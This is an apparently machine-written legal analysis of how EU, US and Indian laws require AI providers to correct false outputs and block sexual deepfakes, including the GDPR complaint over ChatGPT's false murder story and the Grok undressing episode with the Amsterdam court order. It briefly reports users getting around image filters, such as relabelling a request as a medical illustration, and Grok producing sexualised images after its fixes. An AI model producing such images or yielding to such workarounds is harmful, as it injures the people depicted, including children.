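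The final text dropped memorisation. According to COMMUNIA, which campaigns for the public domain and users' rights, the chair explained that memorisation was a technical term without a legal definition. COMMUNIA had welcomed the focus on memorisation because it thought output filters threatened fundamental rights. The concern was reasonable, since a filter that looks for copied text can also block a lawful quotation. But a duty concerning memorisation would have been harder to verify and would have required providers to control what the weights retain.

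Measure 1.4 leaves the method open and applies whether the signatory uses the model in its own product or supplies it to another company. A provider that keeps the weights on its own computers can filter outputs before they reach customers, though a strict reader might object that this stops the delivery of an infringing text and not its generation. If the provider publishes the weights, it cannot rely on such a filter and would have to act earlier, for instance by removing duplicates from the training data or training the model not to recite that data.

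Under Measure 1.5, copyright holders can complain about a breach of a signatory's commitments, and the signatory must respond diligently and "within a reasonable time". A songwriter who gets a chatbot to print one of their lyrics has evidence that the safeguards failed once, but that doesn't prove the safeguards were inappropriate. Peukert and Castets-Renard also make clear that following the code is not the same as complying with copyright law, so the songwriter can still sue.

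### The ban on sexual material

In the Omnibus, the European Parliament and Council added a ban on AI systems that generate realistic intimate or sexually explicit images, video or audio of an identifiable person without that person's explicit consent. A parallel ban covers child sexual abuse material.

Both bans cover systems whose purpose is to make such material, for instance an app that advertises "undressing" people in photographs. Such a provider cannot defend itself by pointing to its safeguards, and the only remedy is to withdraw the app or change what it does. (An app for consensual images is possible, but its provider is expected to have a reliable way to collect and demonstrate consent.)

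A general image generator falls under the bans only if two conditions hold. The forbidden material must be a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" that a user can get without significant technical modification. The system must also lack "reasonable and adequate technical safety measures and other safeguards" that reliably prevent this outcome and "correct observed or reported misuse". One forbidden image therefore does not prove a breach, but a provider with strong filters could still be in breach if it ignored reports that users were bypassing them.

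These last words are the closest the AI Act comes to Article 14 of China's Interim Measures. Both require a provider to act when it learns of a failure. Suppose users discover that an image generator will produce a nude image of a classmate if they call the picture a medical illustration. Once someone reports this, the provider has to block that workaround, but it does not have to show that no others exist. It would probably also suspend the accounts involved.

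Recital 12, part of the explanatory introduction to the Omnibus, gives examples of suitable safeguards. They operate in different places:

| Where the safeguard operates | Examples in recital 12 |
|---|---|
| Training data | Data cleaning |
| Weights | Training the model to refuse |
| Input and output | Safe prompt design, checks on prompts, output controls, classifiers and filters |
| Users and accounts | Usage restrictions, detection of abuse, a way to report content |

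The recital presents these as measures that providers "could" take, so none is compulsory. A provider could apparently comply without changing the weights if its filters worked well enough. The ban also does not require the provider to remove the underlying ability, which would be hard to do without losing lawful uses. Realistic nudes that depict no identifiable person and ordinary pictures of real people both remain legal, and a model that can make both can probably combine them.

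It is less clear how well the safeguards must work. The binding text requires them to "reliably prevent" the material. The recital is more lenient and accepts measures that match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the likelihood of such material. Neither gives a number like China's 90%. Safeguards that stopped 99.9% of attempts could be called reliable, but if users made a million attempts in a month, a thousand forbidden images of people would still get through.

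Consent is also difficult for filters, because a classifier can recognise nudity and perhaps a real face but cannot detect whether the person agreed. The simplest safe policy for a general provider is to block all realistic nude images of real people, including legal ones.

The recital makes some allowance for models that anyone can download. After a report of misuse, the provider has to take only corrective measures that are reasonable for the system and the way it was released. For a downloadable model, that might mean only publishing a safer version. Someone who retrains the model to remove its safeguards has probably made a significant technical modification, in which case the original provider would not be responsible under the ban for the result.

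### Why the Digital Services Act fits badly

Under Article 6 of the DSA, a hosting service such as a social network is not liable for illegal content that a user has stored on it, as long as the service doesn't know about the content or removes it quickly after finding out. Article 16 requires hosting services to let people report illegal content. A report must explain why the content is illegal and give its exact location, such as a web address. The service must then decide on the report in a timely and diligent way. Article 9 covers orders from courts and authorities against specific items of illegal content. These orders must also contain enough information to locate the content, and the provider must tell the authority whether and when it acted.

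This procedure works well for the posts that X deleted at a user's request. It also works if someone copies ChatGPT's story about Holmen into a post on X, because X can delete that post no matter who or what wrote it.

A newly generated answer has no address because it does not exist until someone asks the question. The procedure can remove a copy, but it has no step for changing the system that produces the copies.

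It is also doubtful that the exemption covers chatbots. Article 6 protects the storage of information that a user provided, but Holmen provided only a question, and OpenAI's model composed the accusation. A Munich court has ruled that the exemption does not cover Google's AI Overviews, the generated summaries above its search results. A provider without the exemption lacks the protection that a host has before it learns of illegal content. Ordinary liability law then determines the provider's obligations, which do not automatically include correcting its model.

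The reasons for the exemption are also weaker for chatbot providers. A social network cannot read everything its users post, and Article 8 of the DSA forbids governments from imposing a general duty to monitor those posts. A chatbot provider's software produces every answer and can check each one before the user sees it, though the checks are sometimes wrong.

Articles 34 and 35 of the Digital Services Act suit generated content better because they deal with how a service works rather than with individual items. They apply to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU that the Commission has designated as very large. These companies must assess the systemic risks of their services at least once a year, including the spread of illegal content and harm to fundamental rights. They must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against those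 risks, such as changing a feature or adapting an algorithm. A service's tendency to generate false accusations of crime against private people might count as a systemic risk, though a single false story would not.

The Omnibus connects these duties to the AI Act for AI systems that are part of a very large platform, such as Grok on X, and for systems that themselves qualify as a very large platform or search engine. The DSA risk assessment is the "first point of entry" for both, but the AI Office can still investigate breaches of the AI Act. A chatbot that is below the threshold, or is neither a platform nor a search engine, has no duties under Articles 34 and 35 of the DSA.

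### Who decides what is feasible

The provider makes the first judgement in each case, since it chooses the safeguards and has to justify them later. Codes and guidelines narrow its choices. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have assessed the marking code as adequate, so a signatory can rely on it. According to the European Commission, a provider that does not sign has to show compliance in some other way and may get more questions from regulators. If the Commission had found the code inadequate, it could have imposed common rules. The guidelines are not binding, as William Fry's *Part 1 AI Act Articles 50(1) and 50(2) Transparency Obligations* (2026) notes, and the EU's Court of Justice has the final say on what the Act means, but the law firm expects regulators to follow the guidelines closely.

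The AI Office supervises an AI system when the company that built it, or another company in the same group, also made the underlying model, as with ChatGPT. It also supervises systems that belong to very large platforms or search engines. There are exceptions for some sensitive sectors. National authorities supervise most other systems, including a small company's image app that runs on another company's model. Two regulators could therefore judge the same safeguard differently, at least until a court rules.

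The AI Office can test a provider's claim that a correction is impossible. Under the Omnibus, it can order access to a system, demand explanations and appoint independent experts. If it suspects a breach, it sends the provider preliminary findings that explain which measures it is considering or thinks the provider should take. At this stage, it could propose a filter or further training. In a final decision, it can order the provider to comply within a "reasonable period" and, if the provider does not, impose daily penalties of up to 5% of average daily turnover.

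Jarovsky explains that the fines also differ. Breaching the ban on sexual material can lead to a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, compared with 15 million euros or 3% for failing to mark output. Smaller companies can face lower limits. The larger fine gives providers a strong incentive to block too much when they are unsure whether their image filters are adequate.

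The marking rule and the recital on sexual material both refer to the "state of the art", which will also change. If one large provider finds a cheap way to stop most of the attempts that get through today, regulators can start to expect the others to use it, and a filter that was adequate in December 2026 may be inadequate a year later.

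## Must a model's statements about a person be corrected or erased under data protection law?

The GDPR, unlike the AI Act and the Digital Services Act, gives Arve Hjalmar Holmen himself the right to have false information about him corrected or erased. This right applies to ChatGPT's output. It also applies to the model's weights only if they contain personal data, and European regulators have not agreed on whether they do.

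### Four provisions

The GDPR covers any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, whether true or false. It binds the "controller", the company or body that decides why and how to process the information. An answer that gives Holmen's full name and describes him as a convicted murderer is information about him. Four GDPR provisions determine what he can ask for.

| Provision | Duty | Limit in the wording |
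|---|---|---|
| Article 5(1)(d), accuracy | Erase or rectify inaccurate data without delay | "Every reasonable step", in view of the purpose of the processing |
| Article 16, rectification | Correct inaccurate data at the person's request | None that concerns feasibility |
| Article 17, erasure | Erase data at the person's request on certain grounds, such as unlawful processing | Exceptions, for example for freedom of expression, but none for feasibility |
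| Article 12(3), time limit | Tell the person within one month what action the company has taken | Two further months for complex or numerous requests |

Article 5(1)(d) requires a provider to take every reasonable step to correct or erase inaccurate personal data, but Articles 16 and 17 seem to require that it succeed. The drafters presumably had databases in mind, where the difference hardly matters. With a language model, a provider could take every reasonable step and still fail to make the correction Holmen is entitled to under Article 16. A regulator might read a standard of reasonableness into Article 16, since the right to rectification serves the accuracy principle in Article 5(1)(d), but the text doesn't require that reading.

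The provisions also differ on the remedy. Under Article 5(1)(d), a company may erase or rectify inaccurate data, while Article 16 entitles the person to rectification. A provider that blocks a wrong birth date can argue that no inaccurate date remains to be rectified. The person can reply that they asked for the correct date and the model now gives none.

One month is too short to retrain a large model from scratch, and even three months would barely be enough. Bogen and colleagues mention that a developer could collect many people's requests and retrain once for all of them. That would lower the cost per request, but most people would then wait far longer than Article 12(3) allows.

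A provider might also deny that its output is inaccurate, on the grounds that a language model is meant to produce plausible text. A task force of the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the national regulators, rejected most of this argument in a May 2024 report on ChatGPT. It reasoned that users are likely to take the answers as factually accurate, and that warnings about possible errors are useful but do not satisfy the accuracy principle.

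### Do the weights contain personal data?

Hamburg's data protection authority concluded in its July 2024 discussion paper that people can demand access to, or correction or erasure of, personal data in an AI system's inputs and outputs, but not in the model itself. It reasoned that the model's weights record only abstract relationships between tokens and don't refer to a particular person in the way the GDPR requires, so merely storing a model isn't processing personal data. The authority also concluded that a developer's unlawful use of personal data in training does not make it unlawful to use the finished model.

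The Hamburg view fits how models work, in that no record of Holmen exists for anyone to find. It is also practical, because it applies the law to the part of the service that a provider can control. But the lack of a readable record does not show that a model contains no personal data. An encrypted file contains no readable names either, and it is still personal data for anyone with the key. If a user can get someone's telephone number out of a model by asking for it, the weights must encode the number in some form, even though no single weight contains it. The Hamburg view also leaves a gap for models that anyone can download, because the developer cannot control the outputs of those copies and would have no duty concerning the weights.

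In September 2024, the Irish regulator asked the EDPB whether AI models are anonymous, because the national authorities had no common position. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) says regulators should decide case by case, because personal data may remain "absorbed" in a model's parameters and information can relate to a person even when a company has encoded it so that the link is not apparent.

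A model counts as anonymous only if it is insignificantly likely that somebody could extract personal data about people in the training data directly from the model, and insignificantly likely that somebody could obtain such data by querying it, intentionally or not. The regulator must consider all the means that the provider or anyone else is reasonably likely to use to get the data. The provider must supply evidence, such as records of how it kept personal data out of the training set and how well the model resists known attacks.

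The opinion gives two examples of models that fail this test by design: a model fine-tuned on recordings of a person's voice to mimic it, and any model designed to reply with personal data from its training when someone asks about a specific person. Chatbot providers can argue that they did not build their models for the second purpose, but they would still have to show that queries are very unlikely to produce personal data from training. This is hard to show if a model readily gives the birth dates of politicians. Most large general-purpose models are probably not anonymous on this test, although the EDPB did not say so.

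The opinion also covers falsehoods to some extent. It says that personal data extracted from a model may be "accurate or inaccurate (because statistically inferred)", so showing that ChatGPT had invented the murders would not by itself clear OpenAI. However, the test only concerns people whose data the developer used in training. ChatGPT got Holmen's home town and number of sons right, which suggests that it had learned something about him, but nobody outside OpenAI can easily check this.

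The two views have different consequences.

| | Hamburg's view | EDPB, if the model is anonymous | EDPB, if the model is not anonymous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erasure from the weights | No right to it | No right to it | Possible in principle |
| Personal data in inputs and outputs | GDPR rights apply | GDPR rights apply | GDPR rights apply |
| Effect of unlawful training on later use | None | Should be none | Depends on the case |

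The opinion goes no further than "possible in principle." Even if a model is found to contain some personal data, it may not contain the complainant's data, and the provider may not have to change the weights. Bogen and colleagues observe that lawyers are still debating whether Article 17 covers trained models, though machine learning researchers often assume it does. They consider it an extreme reading to require deleting a whole model at one person's request.

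The last row of the table may matter more to companies. The EDPB's opinion lets regulators choose proportionate measures against unlawful training, which could include erasing the dataset or even the model. A company that deploys someone else's model must assess whether the developer trained it lawfully, and must check more closely where the risks to people are greater. But the regulators' powers address how a developer obtained its data, and a regulator seems unlikely to use them over one false answer.

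Regulators have since moved towards accepting that models can retain personal data and that removing it may be impractical. In guidance of February 2025, France's regulator, the CNIL, accepted that cost or practical difficulty can sometimes justify refusing a request concerning a model. It treated output filters as a possible alternative where retraining would be disproportionate. A year later, in a joint opinion on proposed changes to the GDPR, the EDPB and EDPS (the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees the EU's own institutions) wrote that it might "prove technically difficult" to remove personal data that a model retains. They concluded that companies should tell people about their right to object well before training starts, so that people can object while doing so is still effective.

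### Italy's order and noyb's complaints

Italy's regulator, the Garante, faced this problem before any of these papers existed. At the end of March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data, and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in Italy. In April the Garante set conditions for its return, under which OpenAI had to offer people, including those who did not use ChatGPT, a way to have inaccurate data in its output corrected or, if the state of the art made that impossible, erased.

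This order contained a feasibility clause, which Article 16 lacks. OpenAI told the Garante that it could not yet correct inaccuracies, but it introduced an erasure procedure, and the service returned before the end of the month. Erasure is very unlikely to have meant removing information from the model's weights, which nobody could have done within weeks. OpenAI most likely offered to keep the information out of ChatGPT's answers and to remove it from future training data.

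The Garante's later fine does little to clarify the duty to correct. In December 2024 it fined OpenAI 15 million euros, mainly for training on personal data without an adequate legal basis, informing people poorly, failing to report a data breach and having no age checks. OpenAI appealed to the court in Rome, which reportedly annulled the fine in March 2026. The Garante had passed its file to Ireland's Data Protection Commission because OpenAI had by then established its European headquarters there.

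noyb's first complaint against OpenAI, the one about a public figure's wrong birth date, tests the difference between Articles 16 and 17. OpenAI had said that it could only block the date, and by noyb's account this meant blocking everything else about the person too. That remedy would be out of proportion to the error, and for a public figure it would deprive users of a good deal of true information. noyb filed the complaint with the Austrian regulator, and no decision on it appears to have become public.

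A birth date is nearly the ideal case for correction because it has one true answer that is easy to verify. OpenAI's claim that correction was impossible was also about the model of the time, used without search. The complaint could still lead to a ruling on whether a correct date obtained through search counts as rectification.

OpenAI told the BBC that Holmen's complaint concerned an earlier version of ChatGPT and that the company had since updated its models (BBC, *Man files complaint after ChatGPT said he killed his children*, 2025). The update may well have solved Holmen's immediate problem, but it is a weak defence under the GDPR because it doesn't show that OpenAI did anything about his case in particular, or that the new model is free of the same tendency.

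The case is still pending, and the latest entry in noyb's log is an update from the Irish regulator in June 2025. If that regulator followed Hamburg, it would look only at what ChatGPT says about Holmen now. If it found that the weights contain data about him, it would also have to decide what OpenAI should do about the weights. noyb's request shows how hard that is, because it objects to data left inside the model but asks for fine-tuning, which does not remove that data.

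### The Digital Omnibus and sensitive data

The European Commission has proposed adding this kind of compromise to the GDPR, but only for special categories of data, such as data on health, religion, political opinions and sexual orientation. The proposal is in the data half of the Digital Omnibus, a November 2025 package whose other half amended the AI Act in July 2026.

Article 9 of the GDPR forbids processing sensitive personal data without a specific exception. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that when a company collects sensitive and other data together in bulk and cannot separate the items at the time of collection, the prohibition covers the whole set if it contains even one sensitive item without an exception. This is a serious problem for developers because almost any large collection of web text contains many such items.

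The Commission responded with a new exception for AI development and operation, with conditions in a new Article 9(5). CED (2026), a document from the Council of European Dentists, reproduces the wording. Developers must take measures to avoid collecting sensitive data and must remove any they still find in a dataset or in the model. If removal "requires disproportionate effort", they must instead "effectively protect" the data from use in outputs and from disclosure to third parties. Michael and Kostekoglou (2026) read this as an exception for data that remain despite a developer's diligent efforts to prevent this.

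The EDPB and EDPS broadly supported the idea but wanted developers to prove their case, with a documented effort that considers current technology and the impact on the people concerned. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), adopted some of this advice. One of its recitals gives re-engineering a model to erase what it has memorised as the typical example of disproportionate effort. On 21 October 2026, the member states agreed on a revised text, which Cornelißen (2026) summarises in *Daten-Omnibus*.

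| Version | When protection may replace removal | What the developer must then do |
|---|---|---|
| Commission, November 2025 | Removal takes disproportionate effort | Keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties |
| EDPB and EDPS, February 2026 | Deletion is impossible or disproportionate, and the developer has documented its effort | The same, and prevent reuse for other purposes |
| Council draft, June 2026 | Removal is technically impossible or takes disproportionate effort | The same, and document the assessment and monitor whether the measures work |
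| Council position, October 2026, as Cornelißen summarises it | Deletion is technically impossible | Keep the data out of outputs and away from third parties |

All four versions require removal and allow suppression only as an exception. In practice, the exception would probably cover nearly every trained model, since only retraining is certain to remove a record's influence from the weights. In most cases, the rule would therefore mean deleting the record from the dataset and suppressing it in the model. A threshold of technical impossibility, taken literally, would be harder to meet, since anyone with enough money can retrain a model.

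This division of labour is realistic, but developers still have duties of result. "Effectively protect" has no qualification such as "as far as reasonable", and the Commission's text adds "in any event". A provider whose filter let one person's diagnosis through could be in breach even if it had done everything the technology allowed. The clause moves the demanding duty from the model's weights to its output, which a provider can control better but not perfectly.

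The clause also covers an oddly narrow set of cases. It would give a developer an explicit alternative to removing someone's diagnosis from a model, but not to removing their birth date, which is much less sensitive. It would not apply to Holmen's complaint either, because the GDPR deals with criminal convictions in a separate article. Separately, Latvia warned in comments collected by the Council of the EU that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's technological neutrality, the principle that the same rules apply whatever tools a company uses.

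Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) describes the Digital Omnibus's AI provisions as a necessary settlement of questions that the EDPB had deliberately left open. For model weights, they settle the question only partly. A recital quoted in Wired-Gov's *EU simplification agenda* states that personal data "may in some instances be retained" in an AI model, which is hard to reconcile with Hamburg's view that they never are, but it does not say in which instances. The Council also decided to keep the GDPR's existing definition of personal data, according to White's *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* (2026), so regulators would still have to examine each model.

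The package could also affect erasure more widely through a new article, 88bis in the Council's numbering. It would confirm that companies may rely on a "legitimate interest" to process personal data for AI without consent. If training is lawful, people can no longer demand erasure on the ground that it was unlawful, so they would usually have to object under Article 21 and then request erasure on that basis, possibly after the model has already learned from their data.

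noyb's *AI* (2026), a statement issued two days after the Council's vote, calls the article "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' profits would typically override people's rights. Cornelißen reads it less drastically. The article refers to the existing rule on legitimate interests, which already requires companies to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned. Cornelißen's reading seems closer to the text, but companies do this weighing themselves in the first instance, and few people will ever know that a model has learned from their data.

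None of this is law yet. Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the Council's position, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026), and the European Parliament expects to settle its own in February 2027. The two institutions must then negotiate a common text with the Commission's help. Until they do, the Irish regulator has to decide Holmen's case under the current GDPR, which has no clause that lets suppression replace removal.

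### California's answer

California's Assembly Bill 1008, in force since January 2025, amended the California Consumer Privacy Act to state that personal information can exist in abstract digital formats, such as "artificial intelligence systems that are capable of outputting personal information".

This is close to the EDPB's second test, which covers what users can get out of a model by querying it, but California's test applies to the system, regardless of how the weights encode information. The wording does not settle whether adding a filter is enough to comply. If the filter works, the provider can argue that its system is no longer capable of outputting the information, so it has nothing left to delete. A consumer could reply that the model behind the filter is still capable of it. If the provider's reading is right, suppression would satisfy the law without a special clause like the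 one in the Omnibus.

The bill widened the definition of personal information but did not change the limits on consumers' rights. The right to deletion applies only to information that a business collected from the consumer, so it does not cover most text that a developer gathered from other people's websites. The Act also excludes much publicly available information. A business has 45 days to respond to a request and can extend this once by another 45 days.

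The right to correction is more useful against invented stories because it covers inaccurate information that a business maintains about a consumer, whatever its origin. A Californian in Holmen's position could argue that the exclusion for public information does not apply, because nobody had ever made the murder story public, and that the system was plainly capable of producing it. But the business only has to make "commercially reasonable efforts" to correct the information. OpenAI could answer that connecting ChatGPT to web search was such an effort, and it would not have to show that ChatGPT can never produce the story again.

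## What do laws with deadlines of hours or days ask for?

Data protection law usually gives a company a month or more to answer a request. Some newer rules on intimate images and other illegal posts allow 48 hours, or only three hours. These short deadlines mostly apply to copies of content on a platform, not to the model that generated it.

### 48 hours in the United States

The U.S. Congress' *TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) covers intimate images published without the consent of the person shown. These include real photographs and "digital forgeries", meaning fakes made with AI or other software that a reasonable person could not tell from the real thing. Since May 2025, anyone who knowingly publishes such an image faces up to two years in prison, or three if it shows a minor. Platforms had a further year to set up a removal procedure, and their duties began on 19 May 2026.

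The 48 hours start when the platform receives a valid request. The person in the image, or someone acting for them, must sign the request, say in good faith that the person in it did not consent, and give enough information for the platform to find the image. The platform must then remove the image as soon as possible and within 48 hours. In the same period, it must make "reasonable efforts" to find and remove "any known identical copies".

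Platforms commonly look for copies by computing a short code, called a hash, from each file and comparing the codes. This works well for identical files, but a cropped version may need a second request. A new fake that a generator makes from the same photograph is not a copy.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, enforces the removal duties and can act against a platform that fails to "reasonably comply". According to Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' articles, the penalty is up to $53,088 per violation, and the FTC has opened a website for complaints. Congress also protected platforms that remove a lawful image in good faith. A platform that is unsure about an image and has two days to decide will therefore usually delete it.

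These duties apply to services that "primarily" provide a forum for content from users, and to services that publish non-consensual intimate images as a regular part of their business. X is clearly such a forum, but a chatbot that sends an image to one user in a private conversation probably isn't. Even if a woman had X delete a new fake of herself every day, the company whose model makes the fakes would not have breached the removal rules.

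### Three hours in India

India amended its IT Rules, which govern online platforms and other intermediaries, on 10 February 2026, and the changes took effect ten days later, as the Global Advertising Lawyers Alliance's *India's 2026 IT Rules Amendment* reports. Platforms now have three hours to remove content after a request from the authorities, down from 36, according to DW, the German broadcaster. LexisNexis' *What has government laid down on AI labelling?* (2026) explains that the government shortened the time limits for all content, not just AI-generated content, from between 24 and 36 hours to two or three.

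Three hours is enough time for a platform to delete a post but not to examine a difficult request. Indian authorities can order removal under any Indian law, including those on public order, so some requests will concern political speech that a careful lawyer might want to defend. With so little time, platforms will probably delete that speech too.

The amendments instead place a continuous duty, with no deadline, on services that let users create synthetic content. These services must take reasonable and appropriate technical measures to stop users from creating unlawful material. Hogan Lovells' *India introduces mandatory labelling for AI and 3-hour takedown for illegal content* likewise describes wider duties to detect such content proactively. A provider could presumably comply by using filters, without changing the model's weights.

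### A ban without a deadline in Minnesota

A Minnesota law that took effect on 1 August 2026 applies directly to services that generate images. Whoever owns or controls a website, app or other service "must not allow a user" to "nudify" an image with it, according to the Minnesota Legislature's *New law bans access to nudification technology*. Nudifying means adding an intimate part that the original image did not show, realistically enough that a reasonable person would believe it belongs to the identifiable person pictured.

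The law exempts services that depend on the user's own technical skill, which presumably protects ordinary image editors. The state's attorney general can seek up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use (Minnesota House Research Department, 2026), and an injured person can sue for up to three times their actual damages. A company whose filter let through a hundred such images could therefore face up to $50 million in penalties, even if the filter had stopped a million other attempts.

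xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and the maker of the chatbot Grok, sued to block the law on 27 July. It calls the ban over-inclusive and argues that much less restrictive alternatives exist, according to Сизов (2026), in *Суддя відхиляє прохання xAI заблокувати заборону Міннесоти на додатки для «оголення»*. A federal judge refused to suspend the law while the case continues. As AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* summarises the decision of 4 September, the judge relied mainly on xAI's delay in suing and the absence of irreparable harm. xAI appealed the same day. The decision therefore gives little guidance on whether a state may demand a perfect result from an image generator.

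| Rule | Trigger | Deadline | Object of the duty | Feasibility clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Take It Down Act, removal duty | Valid request from the person shown | 48 hours | The reported image and known identical copies | "Reasonable efforts" for the copies; the FTC acts on failures to "reasonably comply" |
| India, removal duty | Request from the authorities | Three hours | The content in the request | None |
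| India, duty of generating services | None; it applies continuously | None | Unlawful synthetic content that users try to create | Measures must be reasonable and appropriate |
| Minnesota, nudification ban | None; it applies from the first image | None | Use of the service to nudify someone | None in the ban itself |

### What Grok produced

In January 2026, X and xAI had to correct Grok's image generator quickly and in public. People can use Grok through its own app and website, and on X, where its account replies to them in public posts. On or around 29 December 2025, Musk announced that X users could have Grok edit images that other people had posted. Many used it to undress women in images, and some used it to make sexualised pictures of children.

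The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about 3 million sexualised images in the eleven days to 8 January, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children. The Amsterdam District Court's *Interim Judgement* (2026) reports these figures. Many of the images would not break Minnesota's law because they show no intimate part. The estimate works out at roughly 270,000 images a day. At that rate, even if X had fully complied with a 48-hour removal rule, Grok would have produced another half a million images while X was dealing with the first requests.

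No such rule applied yet. The American removal duties were four months away and India had not yet shortened its deadline, so regulators sent letters instead. India's IT ministry told X on 2 January to remove unlawful images, review Grok and report on its actions within 72 hours. Ofcom, the UK's online safety regulator, contacted X on 5 January, asked for an explanation by 9 January and opened a formal investigation on 12 January. These deadlines were as short as those in the new laws, but the companies could meet them by sending a report.

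Indonesia had blocked Grok by 11 January, and California's attorney general had sent xAI a cease-and-desist order by 16 January. On 26 January, the European Commission opened an investigation under the Digital Services Act into whether X had properly assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok's features to its platform. By then the companies had made most of their changes.

### What X and xAI changed

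| Date in January 2026 | Change | How it works |
|---|---|---|
| About 4 January | Stronger safeguards against sexualised images of minors | Includes filters that reject certain requests |
| About 9 January | Image generation for paying users only | Limits access |
| 14 January | Grok's account on X no longer edits pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothing | Unspecified technical measures |
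| Mid-January | No images of people in revealing clothing "where it's illegal" | Depends on the user's location |
| 20 January | Limits on images of real people in revealing clothing, worldwide | Unspecified technical safeguards |

The first change came six days after the launch and the last came 22 days after it. None of the changes the companies described clearly altered the model's weights, although "technical safeguards" could include further training.

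The changes reduced the problem but did not end it. *Musks Chatbot Grok verbreitet weiter sexualisierte Deepfakes* (Jaruszewski, 2026) reported on 7 January, after the first set of filters, that Grok was still producing sexualised images of famous women and minors. On 16 January, *The Guardian* reported that it had used Grok to turn photographs of fully clothed women into short videos of them stripping to bikinis, and had posted the results on X. In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the people shown had not consented (Claims Journal, *Musk's SpaceXSI Denies Liability in UK Lawmaker's Over Grok Images Suit*, 2026).

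Some of this was due to gaps in coverage, which a company can fix with ordinary engineering, rather than to the difficulty of controlling a model. The measure of 14 January covered Grok's account on X, but people could also use Grok elsewhere. The paywall evidently had gaps too, because in March a Dutch non-profit said it could still generate illegal images with a free account. Reuters' finding is harder to explain by gaps in coverage, since it came after the worldwide limits of 20 January.

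The companies could also have switched image editing off until they had tested it, which would have been a faster and more certain remedy. X could introduce the feature in a day, so it could presumably withdraw it as quickly. This would also have stopped users from making lawful edits, a real but temporary loss.

### The Amsterdam order

The non-profit, Offlimits, combats online sexual abuse. It went to court because it thought regulators were moving too slowly, according to *Dutch Court Orders X, Grok to Stop AI-Generated Sexual Abuse Content* (Jahangir, 2026). Offlimits wrote to the companies on 4 February, got no reply, and asked the Amsterdam District Court for an urgent order two weeks later. On 6 March, the companies' lawyers wrote that their clients "categorically reject any suggestion" that Grok still permitted non-consensual intimate images of real people.

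Three days later, Offlimits tested Grok again. It obtained a video, made from a real man's photograph, that undressed him, and Grok did not check whether he had agreed. It also obtained sexualised images of a fictional girl who Offlimits said looked about 14. The judge did not decide whether those images were illegal but thought they also cast doubt on the safeguards for minors.

Both sides agreed that Grok should not produce such material, so they argued about whether the companies had done enough. The companies said their safeguards made child abuse images impossible to generate, but also that nobody could technically guarantee 100% compliance. The judge pointed out that these claims were inconsistent. She also noted that the measures of 4 and 20 January apparently did not cover Grok's stand-alone app.

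The companies replied that they had repeated Offlimits' requests and that Grok had refused them. This did not persuade the judge, and it shouldn't have. Grok's output varies, and the companies may have changed a filter in the meantime, so a later refusal doesn't show that Grok couldn't have produced the earlier video. The companies also hadn't tested requests that mentioned a minor's age, because they considered such tests illegal. That may be a good legal reason, but it left them with less evidence for a categorical claim.

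On 26 March, the court prohibited xAI from using Grok's functions to generate or distribute sexual images that undress people who live in the Netherlands and have not explicitly consented. It also prohibited child sexual abuse material in the Netherlands and barred X from offering Grok on its platform while xAI was in breach. Each of the three companies in the case must pay 100,000 euros for every day it fails to comply, up to 10 million euros. The same day, the European Parliament voted for an EU ban on AI systems that generate such material.

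The order took effect immediately, which is the shortest deadline of all the rules discussed here. Unlike the removal laws, it applies to what the generator makes. It imposes a duty of result, and the judge said the companies would owe nothing if they made the images impossible to generate, "as they themselves claim". A company that had measured its failure rate and claimed only that it was low might have received a different order.

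The judge left the choice of method to xAI. It may add filters, train Grok further or withdraw the feature, but it has to explain in writing how it has complied. xAI argued that users make the images and Grok is only their tool. The judge answered that xAI controls what Grok can do and is therefore the right party to prevent unlawful images, whether or not it is also liable for them.

The Dutch order also imposes the same penalty for one forbidden image in a day as for a thousand, so a provider that cannot get to zero gains little by cutting the number from a thousand to one. Minnesota's maximum penalty instead rises with each use, so partial improvement lowers it, but it has no obvious ceiling.

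Offlimits (2026) describes the order as a worldwide ban in practice, because Grok does not check where the person in a picture lives. The order probably does have this effect, since no filter can determine someone's country of residence from their face. Legally, though, an image that undresses someone who lives in Canada would not breach the order.

The order is provisional, and no appeal ruling appears to have become public.

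### Copies and the generator after March

By September 2026, X had restricted Grok more tightly but still hosted child abuse material that users themselves had posted, according to PCWPlus' *Bármit is mond Elon Musk*, which cites investigations by *The New York Times* and the Canadian Centre for Child Protection. On a platform of that size, deleting copies is easy only when somebody has found and reported the file.

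xAI has also acted against users. In July 2026 it sued a man in Texas whom it accuses of making sexual deepfakes of adults and children with Grok. It told the court that it had suspended 52,222 accounts that year and sent 73,604 reports to the US clearing house for missing and exploited children, as InternetUA's *xAI вперше подала до суду на користувача Grok* (2026) reports. A suspension stops one person, at least until they open another account, but leaves the generator as it was.

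A lawsuit in London concerns both the removal of existing images and the prevention of new ones. Jess Asato, a British member of parliament, is suing xAI, now called SpaceXSI, over sexualised images that users made of her with Grok. The company says it has removed those that broke its terms, including a video that showed someone drugging her with chloroform. It left others online because, in its view, reasonable people would see that they were fake. Asato also wants the court to order "effective and permanent technical measures" to stop Grok from making manipulated images of her. In its defence of 29 October, SpaceXSI denies that she is entitled to such an order.

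Such an order would be narrower than the Dutch one because it would protect a single person, whose face a company could train a filter to recognise. But keeping the protection "permanent" would be hard for a company that replaces its models every few months, since it would have to get it working again in each new version.

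## Can content be removed from or corrected in a trained model?

A developer can be certain of removing training data's influence from a model only by training it again without that data. Methods that need less computation give a weaker guarantee, and most methods researchers now call "unlearning" make an output less likely but don't show that the data no longer influences the model. Correcting a single false fact is more feasible, but the correction often fails in ordinary use, and with some methods a hundred successive corrections ruin the model.

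### Retraining without the data

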